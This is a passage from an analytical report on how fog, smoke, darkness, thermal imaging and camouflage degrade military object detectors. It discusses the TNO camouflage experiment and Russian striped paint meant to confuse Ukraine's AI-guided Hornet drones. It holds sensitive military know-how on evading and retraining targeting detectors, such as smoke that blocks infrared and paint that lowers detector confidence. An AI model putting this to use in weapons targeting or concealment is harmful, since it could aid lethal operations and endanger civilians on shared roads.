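| 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| 0.14 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

At a fog density of 0.09, in the middle of the range, the clear-trained detector lost 47.9 points. Training on fog regained 32.0 of them, or two thirds, so the main problem there was unfamiliarity, which training can fix. At 0.14, the dense end, training regained only 7.1 of the 54.5 points lost, or 13%, probably because the fog hid most of the visual evidence. Training on fog also lowered performance in clear air by 5.2 points.

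Levy Birkental and colleagues made their artificial fog thickest in the centre of the image, where most of the drones were. When they spread it evenly, the detector trained on clear images scored 49.2 in the lightest fog and 11.4 in the densest, so the table overstates the loss in evenly spread fog. Both studies also trained and tested on fog from the same formula, so the recovery is a best case. Real fog drifts and varies in density, and Pouladi and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the detectors would work in it.

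### Why fog hid the drones but not the cars

Distance explains much of the disagreement. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, a car 20 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast, a drone 200 metres away keeps 5%, and one at 400 metres keeps 0.25%. Dashcam images contain many nearby cars, which may be why the car scores barely changed.

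The target and its background probably matter too. A car on a street has wheels, windows and a shadow, some of which may remain visible when others fade, while a distant drone is a small dark shape on a plain sky. Levy Birkental and colleagues point to an earlier system, WARLearn, whose score on everyday objects in busy scenes stayed stable across the same ten fog densities. Training on foggy images must have helped WARLearn, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because their own fog-trained detector still fell to 9.3.

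The two kinds of study also count hidden objects differently. Researchers who add artificial fog keep the labels from the clear image, so a drone that has completely vanished still counts as a miss. ACDC's annotators could consult the video and the matching clear image, but they left an area unlabelled if they still could not tell what it showed. The test may therefore leave out vehicles deep in the fog that an operator would need to know about, which would inflate the detectors' scores.

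The drone studies compare the same scenes with and without fog, but the driving study compares foggy Swiss scenes with clear American ones. Its near-zero loss is therefore weak evidence that fog is harmless, even for cars.

Which results apply to a military user depends mostly on range. An attack drone 30 metres from a truck views it from about the same distance as a dashcam might, but a reconnaissance drone a few kilometres away can lose its target in air too clear to count as fog. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026) examines airborne cameras that record many narrow colour bands. Haze, smoke and dust limited detection the most, and their effects were sharpest at visibilities of 2 to 6 kilometres. In clearer air, the main limit was how much of a pixel the target filled.

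### How smoke, dust and fog affect infrared light

Particles in the air weaken the light from a target by absorbing or scattering it. Scattering also sends stray daylight into the camera, which produces the grey veil in the fog equation. The effect depends largely on the size of the particles compared with the wavelength of the light. Visible light has wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Most thermal cameras work at 8 to 14 micrometres, and some at 3 to 5.

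Smoke from burning wood or fuel consists mainly of particles smaller than a micrometre. They scatter visible light strongly but are small compared with the wavelengths a thermal camera detects, so the camera can often see a vehicle through smoke that is opaque to the eye. Fog droplets are commonly several micrometres across or larger, so they scatter thermal radiation too. Thermal cameras may see somewhat farther than ordinary ones in light fog, but thick fog blocks their view. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports that dense fog and light rain hampered both ordinary and thermal cameras during the search for drones that closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours. Dust from vehicles and explosions contains grains of many sizes, and the coarse ones block both visible light and thermal radiation until they settle.

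Armies also make smoke specifically to block infrared. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army smoke generator that can release three materials. Fog oil blocks visible light, graphite blocks infrared and carbon fibre blocks radar. An army that releases fog oil and graphite together can hide a vehicle from a drone that carries both colour and thermal cameras. Burning phosphorus, another military smoke, also gives off heat that can mask what is behind it.

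### When thermal cameras help

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so it works without daylight, but it relies on differences in temperature. The sun may heat a steel hull above the temperature of the ground by day, and the hull may cool below it on a clear night. The two pass through the same temperature, usually around dawn and dusk, and a parked vehicle can then be hard to distinguish from the background, an effect called thermal crossover. A running engine or warm tracks can still make the vehicle visible, while rain tends to reduce contrast further by evening out temperatures. Surfaces also differ in how well they emit heat, so two objects can look different at the same temperature or alike at different temperatures.

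In civilian tests, detectors trained on thermal images often do better than those trained on colour ones. *Let Each Modality Play to Its Strengths in RGB-Event Moving Object Detection* (2026) reports scores, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, of 78.9 for thermal and 74.0 for colour on M3FD, a dataset of paired images. On a similar dataset from the camera maker FLIR, thermal scored 90.7 and colour 88.3. Colour did better on VEDAI, a set of aerial images of vehicles, but the other images in VEDAI are near-infrared, not thermal. Near-infrared cameras record mostly reflected sunlight, so they lack the main advantage of thermal cameras at night.

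Thermal images had a larger advantage over colour in an aerial survey of red deer, which stand out because they are warmer than the ground. *When One Modality Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an mAP of 74.1 for thermal images and 56.2 for colour, averaged over the stricter thresholds. A truck with a hot engine may stand out in the same way, but one parked overnight does not. Scores averaged over a whole dataset also cannot show how much worse a thermal detector does in the hour around dawn, when an attack may be most likely.

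### Moving a detector from colour to thermal images

Using a thermal camera does not solve the problem if the detector was trained on colour photographs. In a thermal image, paint and markings largely disappear, a warm engine stands out and windows may look opaque. The shift is severe, but it is still a covariate shift because the vehicle is the same.

*Thermal-Det* (Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested six colour-trained detectors on thermal images without retraining them. The detectors accept the names of the objects to find as text. Average precision ranged from 25 to 36 on one set of FLIR images, from 19 to 48 on a surveillance set called CAMEL and from 3 to 8 on a harder FLIR set. The paper gives no scores for colour images of the same scenes, so readers cannot calculate the loss from the change of camera. That change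 is not the only reason for the low scores, because small objects such as motorcycles remained difficult even for detectors trained on labelled thermal images.

To adapt a detector without labels for real thermal images, Ranasinghe and colleagues converted more than a million labelled colour images into artificial thermal ones. They also used distillation on paired images, training a detector that saw the thermal image to imitate one that saw the colour image. The resulting model scored 37.2 on the first FLIR set and 51.1 on CAMEL, compared with 35.9 and 48.2 for the best colour-trained detectors. A detector fine-tuned on labelled thermal images did much better on people in the harder FLIR set, scoring 51.2 compared with the new model's 36.6.

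Armies have some thermal data of their own. *Meta-UDA* (2021) uses DSIAC, a US defence dataset of visible and mid-wave infrared images of targets at different ranges. The paper addresses a common military situation, in which developers have labels for the visible images but not the thermal ones. Such data is closer to the battlefield than images of deer or city traffic, though it cannot include an opponent's newest vehicles.

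### Detectors in military smoke

Narayanan and colleagues ran the closest available test of detectors in military smoke. They released fog oil from US Army generators over a test range and filmed cars, vans, pickups, mannequins and barriers from a drone and a ground robot. Lasers measured the share of red light that passed through the smoke, which ranged from 100% to less than 1%.

On the drone's images, four detectors scored between 49.9 and 69.3 for vehicles at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On the ground robot's images, they scored between 28.7 and 69.3. One of the four, YOLOX, often detected the small boards that the researchers had set up to measure the smoke as vehicles. Smoke-removal software raised Faster R-CNN's score on the drone images from 55.3 to 73.1, but YOLOX's only from 49.9 to 51.5. The largest gains were bigger than the fog studies would suggest, perhaps because the researchers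 cleaned the training images as well as the test images, so the detectors had trained on images with the traces that the software leaves behind.

The researchers also filmed the scenes without smoke but published no detector scores for those images, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much the smoke reduced performance. Scoring the same detectors on the smoke-free images would measure the reduction. They also recorded thermal images but did not analyse them. Those images could show how much a thermal camera helps in fog oil, but testing smoke made to block infrared would need a new trial with graphite.

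No public study appears to report how much accuracy a detector loses in fog, smoke or darkness in combat. The civilian figures probably understate the loss at night for colour cameras, because cars in traffic have headlights and often drive under street lamps, while military vehicles near the front drive without lights. The figures are harder to apply to smoke, because a smoke screen is patchy and moves with the wind. A drone that circles for a minute may get a clear view through a gap, but one on its final approach may have only a second or two to find its target.

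## An experiment on camouflaged military vehicles

Unlike smoke and darkness, camouflage changes the vehicle itself. Crews tie branches to the hull, drape nets over it or fit a special cover. Photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so a detector may have been trained on none. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of camouflage on detection in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. Most of them work at TNO, a Dutch research institute with a defence branch. They scored one detector on the same types of military vehicle with and without camouflage, a comparison missing from the Maven figures and the smoke trial. They also tried to improve the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles by adding artificial camouflage to the training photographs.

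### How much accuracy the detector lost

The researchers fine-tuned GroundingDINO, a text-prompted detector, on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage. For the test, they collected 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web, but they could find camouflaged examples of only seven of the types. These were the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 self-propelled howitzers, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle and the Fennek, a wheeled scout car. Another 190 photographs showed the same seven types without camouflage.

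The scores are mAP over the ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, averaged over three training runs:

| Camouflage | Test images | Vehicle types | mAP | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 7 | 86.6 | | |
| Foliage | 93 | 7 | 54.1 | 32.5 | 38% |
| Netting | 141 | 7 | 60.4 | 26.2 | 30% |
| Multi-spectral | 69 | 4 | 75.4 | 11.2 | 13% |
| All camouflage | 303 | 7 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 34% |

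Multi-spectral camouflage is a cover or coating that makes a vehicle harder to pick out in both visible and infrared light. The test images were ordinary photographs, so the experiment did not measure how well this camouflage works against a thermal camera.

The small loss for multi-spectral camouflage is also uncertain, because the researchers found such photographs for only four of the seven vehicle types (the Leopard 2, M1A2, CV90 and Fennek). This set so has no howitzers and one tank fewer to confuse. Under the usual scoring rules, a Leopard 2 mislabelled as a T-90 would not count as a false alarm here, because the set contains no T-90s and so that class is not scored. A fair comparison would need the uncamouflaged score for these four types alone, which the paper does not give. If they are easier to tell apart than all seven, the true loss is larger than 11.2 points.

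### Wrong names on visible vehicles

Most of the photographs were close-ups from ground level, and the vehicles were generally still easy to see. Stein and colleagues conclude that the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart rather than finding the vehicles. Every type except the Fennek has a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, and a few branches can easily cover the details that distinguish a Leopard 2 from an M1A2.

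If the detector draws a perfect box around a Leopard 2 but labels it "M1A2", this counts as two errors, a missed Leopard 2 and a false M1A2. The mistake doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to know whether there is a tank in the treeline. But the seven types include both Russian and Western tanks, so an operator in Ukraine could attack a friendly crew if the detector labels a Leopard 2 as a T-90.

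The researchers did not publish a score that ignores vehicle type, which would show how much of the 29.8-point loss came from confusing one type with another. Their explanation fits the photographs, but they haven't measured it.

### How camouflage alters the cues

Camouflage, like snow on a tank, is a covariate shift. Stein and colleagues attribute the different losses to how each kind of camouflage changes the image. Branches and nets hide parts of the vehicle and break up its outline, which removes edges and shapes that the detector uses. Multi-spectral covers change the surface texture but leave most of the shape intact, although they often hide part of the wheels and barrel.

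Research on ordinary photographs supports this account. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of cue at a time from pictures of everyday objects and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted local shape (the form of an object's parts) by cutting each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A standard image classifier kept only 28% of its original accuracy, while people kept 76%. When the researchers smoothed away the texture instead, the classifier kept 80%.

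Better training raised the figure from 28% to 62%, so training can partly fix the weakness. But MobileNet, a family of small networks for phones and similar devices, still depended heavily on local shape. Foliage and nets may therefore be a particular problem for some edge models, though Burgert and colleagues tested classifiers on everyday objects, not detectors on vehicles.

They also found that models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than models for ordinary photographs do. A multi-spectral cover that does little harm to a detector at ground level could therefore do more harm to one on a drone.

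Stein and colleagues tested only conventional camouflage. Patterns that a computer optimises against a detector are a different threat. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that such patterns cut average precision by more than 38% in tests.

### Adding camouflage to the training photographs

To begin the repair, the researchers gave two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, written instructions to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage to the 360 training photographs without changing the vehicle or the scene. For variety, some instructions specified hay or moss instead of branches, and tarpaulin or hessian instead of standard nets.

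Each method produced 1,080 edited images. GroundingDINO drew the boxes around the vehicles, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by eye. The vehicle names needed no checking because each edited image kept the vehicle type of its original.

The researchers then trained the detector on a mix of three quarters real photographs and one quarter edited images. They had only 360 real photographs, so they repeated each one nine times to reach that proportion. As a crude alternative to the editing models, they also drew parallel black bars across the photographs, covering 20% to 40% of each.

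| Images added to the real photographs | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Edits by fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Qwen's edits raised the overall score by 13.1 points, which is 44% of the loss. Foliage gained 20.1 points and netting 14.4, and performance on uncamouflaged vehicles did not suffer. (The overall 69.9 is lower than all three of Qwen's separate scores, probably because pooling the images adds false alarms that the multi-spectral set leaves out.)

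Training could therefore recover at least 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points. The other 16.7 may reflect details that the camouflage hid, or differences between the artificial camouflage and real camouflage. Training the detector on photographs of real camouflage would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not try it.

Training with black bars recovered 5.8 points, even though the bars look nothing like camouflage, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Adding black bars to Qwen's edits brought no further gain, so the edits seem to provide that benefit already.

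Stein and colleagues attribute the remaining 7.3-point advantage of Qwen's edits over the bars to realism. They may be right, but the edits were also more varied, and the bars crossed the background as well as the vehicle. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which more variety in synthetic images helped more than greater realism. The TNO experiment changed variety and realism together, so it can't show which mattered.

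### Too many synthetic images

The detector's score on camouflaged vehicles fell as Qwen's synthetic edits made up more of the training mix, from 69.9 at a quarter to 61.5 at a half and 54.9 with no real photographs. A detector trained only on Flux's edits did much worse, scoring 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones.

The likely reason is that the detector learned a new shortcut. Editing leaves traces that real photographs lack, and a detector trained only on edited images can learn to depend on them. Flux, for example, tended to draw the camouflage more sharply than the rest of the photograph. But blurring its images did not help consistently, and neither did discarding the roughly 10% of edits with obvious faults, such as an enlarged or missing barrel. Flux's images were probably worse for some other reason, perhaps because it followed the instructions less closely.

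*Rethinking Camouflage Image Generation towards a Training-Free Paradigm* (2026) found a similar irregularity with camouflaged objects in general. It generated surroundings to conceal an object, rather than a covering for it. It reports that these images improved two detectors on four benchmarks, but that the gains did not rise steadily with the share of synthetic images.

The focus on the one-quarter mix also makes the TNO result look slightly better than it should. Stein and colleagues chose to focus on that mix because it did best in the tests, and the best of several results tends to be partly lucky. But their training procedure may have made the result look worse, because it kept the version of the detector that did best on uncamouflaged vehicles, which was not necessarily the best one for camouflaged vehicles.

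### Why multi-spectral camouflage was harder to imitate

For multi-spectral camouflage, Qwen's edits lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, and Flux's lowered it to 66.5. Both models produced plausible branches and nets, but neither could reproduce a multi-spectral cover from a written description, so the detector was learning to recognise vehicles under a material that doesn't exist. The models probably failed because such covers are rare in their training images.

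The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen on pairs of images showing a vehicle before and after camouflage. Nobody had photographed the same vehicle both ways, so they started with real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, used Qwen to remove the camouflage and picked the most convincing results by hand. They then fine-tuned the model to turn each artificial "before" image into the real "after" one. To keep the training small, they used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

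Fine-tuning on only 14 pairs raised the score on multi-spectral camouflage to 76.5. The score reached 79.8 when edited images made up half of the training mix, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles then fell to 64.9. Fine-tuning on 37 pairs for foliage and 24 for netting did not help, because the original model already drew both well.

These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The standard deviation over three runs was 4.6 points for Qwen's 70.9 and 6.4 for the fine-tuned model's 76.5, so neither result is clearly different from the original 75.4. The harm from bad edits is still credible, because both unmodified editors stayed below 75.4 in every mix. The improvement to 79.8 is less certain, because black bars, which contain no information about multi-spectral covers, reached 77.3 when they made up half of the mix.

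A simpler remedy would have been to add the 14 real photographs directly to the detector's training set. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work on military vehicles in which a few real images greatly improved a detector trained on simulated ones. Stein and colleagues used their real camouflaged photographs only to train the image editor, so an army with 14 such photographs cannot tell from this experiment how best to use them.

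### How far the scores can be trusted

All the results come from one detector, GroundingDINO, and a different design might lose more or less accuracy. GroundingDINO is also much larger than the YOLO models that developers usually put on drones, so the experiment does not show how well an edge model would detect camouflaged vehicles.

The test sets are small. The foliage set has 93 images of seven vehicle types, or about 13 per type, so recognising one more vehicle could raise the foliage score by roughly a point. The number of images also differs between types and between kinds of camouflage, which makes it risky to rank foliage above netting on a gap of 6.3 points.

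The camouflaged and uncamouflaged photographs also show different scenes. Crews tend to camouflage vehicles in woods and fields, so some of the 29.8-point loss may come from unfamiliar backgrounds.

Photographs on the web are usually sharper and better framed than footage from the front. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), another TNO study, a general-purpose classifier sorted vehicles from three Ukrainian videos into broad groups such as trucks and armoured personnel carriers. It was right 81%, 88% and 45% of the time, depending on video quality. The experiment by Stein and colleagues did not test the effects of camouflage and poor footage together.

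### Small targets seen from the air

From a high-flying drone, a vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels, and its wheels and turret shape are hard to make out even without camouflage. A net has less detail to hide, but the detector can also lose less before it fails. If the net hides the remaining outline, the detector is more likely to miss the vehicle altogether than to confuse it with another type. The 34% drop in the close-up test is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from the air, which could be much larger.

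The closest aerial test is a Chinese study, *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which a drone flew over camouflaged scale models of tanks, missile vehicles and jeeps. On average the targets filled between 0.014% and 0.031% of the image, equivalent to squares about 26 to 39 pixels wide. The researchers trained a small YOLO detector for each of three cameras, which recorded near-infrared light, heat and polarisation. Polarisation is the direction in which light waves vibrate, and it can differ between artificial surfaces and vegetation.

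| Camera | Precision | Recall | mAP (IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 92% | 62% | 77.2 |
| Near-infrared | 92% | 59% | 75.7 |
| Thermal | 87% | 52% | 73.1 |
| All three combined | 90% | 70% | 82.7 |

The boxes these detectors drew were usually right, but the thermal detector missed almost half of the targets. In the close-up test, by contrast, finding the vehicles was the easy part. Combining the cameras raised recall to 70% and took only 16 milliseconds per image on the drone's onboard computer.

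These detectors had trained on the same camouflaged models, so unfamiliar camouflage did not cause the misses. Size alone may explain some of them, as Wang and colleagues did not test the models uncovered. They attribute some thermal misses to bare metal, which emits little heat radiation. Real vehicles are painted, and most paint emits it well, so a thermal camera may detect a real tank with a warm engine more easily.

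Distance can also weaken camouflage. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025) tested YOLOv4-tiny, a very small detector, on photographs with a camouflaged person pasted in at various distances. The detector's confidence generally fell as the figure shrank, but with one high-contrast pattern in a city scene it rose with distance. Up close, the pattern broke up the human form so thoroughly that the detector did not recognise a person. From farther away, the pattern's details were too small to matter. The same could happen to disruptive paint on a vehicle, such as stripes, but not to a heap of branches, which hides the outline at any distance.

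In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, a Czech field trial with human observers, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues (2025) found a thermal scope effective at revealing people and vehicles behind vegetation or camouflage materials at 180 to 360 metres. The observers had three minutes to scan a scene, which is an easier task than a detector on a moving drone faces, and the trial did not focus on covers made to block heat.

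Synthetic images can help thermal detectors too, at least for vehicles without camouflage. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on thermal drone images from three datasets and tested it on two others, where it scored 50.8 and 25.6. They then converted colour photographs from the two new datasets into artificial thermal images. Adding these to the training set raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4. Extending this method to camouflaged vehicles would be difficult, because a colour photograph of a net does not show how warm the engine underneath is or how much of its heat gets through.

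## Striped Russian trucks and AI-guided Hornet drones

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white stripes. Unlike the nets and branches crews use to hide vehicles, the stripes make a truck easier for a person to spot. They were probably meant to confuse the software on Ukraine's Hornet drones, which had been destroying supply trucks far behind the front.

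The Hornet is a small fixed-wing attack drone made by the US company Perennial Autonomy and reportedly costs $5,000 to $6,000. Altman (2026) interviewed an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov for *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The officer's unit had used Hornets for almost a year. The basic version flies about 50 km. Azov tested longer-range modifications in early winter and first used them in combat in January or February 2026. In April, Khomenko reported strikes on military vehicles up to 65 km inside Russian-held territory. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that analysts counted 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

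The earliest known report of a striped truck dates from 30 May, according to UNITED24 Media. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural trucks, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both covered even the wheels. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may be a later version of the paint. But the photographs appeared within days of each other, so different crews may have chosen different patterns. The number of trucks painted is also unclear.

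The drone campaign kept growing. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2 September 2026). That is over 100 a day, though the figure doesn't measure how many trucks were hit. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

### How a Hornet attacks a truck

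The manufacturer publishes few details, so Shumlianskyi's *American Hornet* (2026) relies on Russian examinations of wreckage and on media reports. The drone has one camera facing down and another facing forward. Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* explains that the software lets the drone navigate without GPS by comparing the downward camera's view with stored maps.

Each Ukrainian unit hunts along its own stretch of road, and intelligence officers tell it which vehicles and cargoes matter most. The Hornet usually flies along the road at up to 200 metres while its software scans for known types of vehicle. The operator sees the suggested type on the screen and chooses which vehicle to attack. In one video that Forces News describes, the label on a target changes from "Manual" to "Unknown" to "Veh Arm", apparently short for "vehicle armour", before the strike.

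The drone can lock on to a target from about 300 to 500 metres and then steer itself. At its top diving speed of 200 km/h, it covers that distance in 5 to 9 seconds. It doesn't need a radio link during the dive, so a jammer on the truck is largely useless.

The Azov officer told Altman that the drone can also identify and attack a target without human involvement, but that his unit's policy is to leave the decision to the operator. He said a person "usually" makes that decision. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

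Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant to work while the software is searching, before anyone has chosen a target. An operator watching video from one drone will probably notice a striped truck whether or not the software marks it, but an operator supervising several drones may look only at marked vehicles and could miss an unmarked one. During the dive, the software has to follow an object the operator has already picked out, and the stripes' strong contrast may even make that easier. The paint should therefore help most against drones that work with little supervision.

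### Why stripes might confuse the software

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the software's training images. The paint causes a covariate shift, as snow or netting does. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, said that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with each label. Dark green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious cues. Stripes cover the green and add strong edges unrelated to the truck's shape.

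The paint can work by lowering the software's confidence that the vehicle is a military truck, even if the software doesn't mistake it for something else. Suppose a detector marks any vehicle that it labels a military truck with at least 60% confidence. If stripes reduce its confidence from 85% to 45%, it won't mark the truck. The developers could lower the threshold to 40%, but the detector would then also mark more civilian lorries.

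De Cubber points out that armed forces have good reason to keep their detectors narrow, since a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Hornets look for targets on roads that both soldiers and civilians use. A narrow detector is safer for civilians but more likely to miss a military truck in unfamiliar paint.

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed old tyres on the wings of its bombers. Newdick's publication, The War Zone, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored image of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of a problem for AI. With the tyres in place, she said, "a lot of computer vision models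 have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Newdick treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore's quoted words support the narrower conclusion that tyres can disrupt some vision models. She gave no figures and did not say which models had failed. A parked bomber seen from above is also easier to disguise than a truck that a drone can view from many angles.

### Evidence that the paint works

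No report published by early December 2026 appears to give a recognition rate for striped trucks or compare strikes on striped and plain ones. Even the paint's purpose is inferred from its timing, the captions of Russian military bloggers and the opinions of outside experts. The Russian site www1.ru describes the stripes as a defence against the Hornet's optics in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), but says their effectiveness is unknown.

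Several Russian bloggers doubted that the stripes would work. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that the channel Two Majors tried Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which recognised both the truck and the camouflage. This is weak evidence about the Hornet, because those services run large models in data centres and the Hornet's software has to run on the drone. But the result does suggest that the stripes leave enough information in the image to recognise a truck. If so, the problem for a smaller model is mainly unfamiliarity with the stripes, which training can reduce.

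The Azov officer told Altman on 9 June that Russia had no effective countermeasure. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the paint had first been reported only ten days earlier. The heavy use of Hornets that summer shows that the paint did not stop the campaign, but not whether painted trucks survived more often than plain ones.

The effect also depends on the camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, said dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal imaging (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage*, Modern Ghana, 2026, republished from France 24). Shumlianskyi, however, describes the Hornet's two cameras as daytime cameras and mentions Russian reports from early spring 2026 of experiments with a thermal one. If most Hornets still lack thermal cameras, the stripes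 remain relevant.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer of a Russian drone developer, has made the latest detailed comments on the Hornet's recognition. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), published on 27 October, he says that the drone flies to a road, turns along it, switches on its recognition system and looks for the types of object in its database. Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026) adds his claim that it confuses similar objects, such as trucks and buses. Kuzyakin works for one side in the war and offers no measurements, but if he is right about the buses, De Cubber's worry about civilian vehicles is a practical one.

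A direct test would be to film the same trucks from the same heights before and after painting, then run the same detector on both sets of images. Comparing road losses of painted and unpainted trucks would be less reliable, because the army may have first painted the trucks on the most dangerous routes, and those trucks could suffer heavier losses even if the paint helped.

### Retraining and its side effects

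Humphreys expects any one paint pattern to have a "brief shelf life". Developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again.

The retrained model might find painted trucks more easily than plain ones. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so developers could train a drone to detect the stripes. The stripes would then identify a truck as military more clearly than green paint does, since civilian trucks can also be green.

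A detector that relies on stripes has learned a shortcut. It may miss a truck painted with swirls, and it could flag a worthless wreck painted with stripes. Marijan warns that training too aggressively on one pattern could also make the system flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Developers would therefore need to test a new model on civilian traffic as well as striped trucks before deploying it.

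Developers could add stripes to images of trucks that they have already labelled, so they may not need thousands of new photographs. Stein and colleagues similarly added artificial nets and branches to their images and recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy. But that was mostly on close-ups from the ground, so the method may work less well for a drone's view of a road.

They could also train on trucks in hundreds of random patterns, so that the model learns to ignore the surface and rely on shape. This might prepare it for paint that nobody has used yet. But surface cues such as green paint help to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one of the same shape. A detector that ignored them would probably recognise more painted trucks, but it would also raise more false alarms on roads that civilians also use.

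### How fast each side can adapt

Ukraine's delay runs from the first sighting of a new pattern until drones take off with a model that recognises it. Someone has to find images of the painted trucks, label them, retrain the model, test it and load it onto the drones. Russia's delay is the time it takes to paint enough trucks for the pattern to be worthwhile.

Suppose an army repaints its trucks at a steady rate over 30 days. If its opponent needs 10 days from the first sighting to field a retrained model, only a third of the trucks have the new paint when the paint stops working. If retraining takes 60 days, the whole fleet is painted by day 30 and stays protected for another 30 days. These figures are invented because neither side has published its own.

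Ukraine's drones along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and new data goes into model training every day, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. In 2026 the ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies can train and test military models on data close to battlefield conditions. A model trained on last week's video can learn about snow, new paint or a new vehicle much sooner than one trained on a fixed collection of old photographs.

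Finding the right images in all that video may be harder. The ministry said in 2025 that Avengers, its system for analysing video streams, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment. If such a system misses striped trucks, it cannot pick them out for retraining. People would then have to find the first examples, which should be easy in this case because the stripes are so conspicuous.

It is unclear whether this data reaches the Hornet. Janes's source said Perennial Autonomy developed the guidance and targeting system in-house, and the reports on the Dataroom do not name the company as a user. Shumlianskyi cites Russian industry sources who believe the developers keep changing the drone in response to combat experience. The Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics.

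Getting a new model onto the drones should be fairly quick. Each Hornet flies only one attack, so with more than 100 used a day, the old stock soon runs out, and units may be able to update stored drones before launch. Developers can copy one new model to every drone, whereas someone has to repaint each truck by hand.

Russia has an advantage because paint is cheap and each crew can choose its own pattern. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be for software to cope with unlimited patterns. He cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on a vision problem and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. Marijan also sees the paint as part of a war of attrition, in which forcing the other side to adapt is useful in itself. On that view, a pattern that works for two weeks may be worth the cost of the paint.

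But Russia gets poor feedback on whether the paint works. A commander can see which trucks were hit, but cannot easily tell whether a surviving truck escaped because of its paint or because no drone was searching the area, so changing the pattern is largely guesswork.

### Arbitrary and optimised patterns

The painted trucks show no clear sign that anyone designed their patterns against the Hornet's actual model. An arbitrary pattern works, if it does, because the model's training data did not include it. The pattern's designer needs no knowledge of the model, but cannot predict how much the pattern will help.

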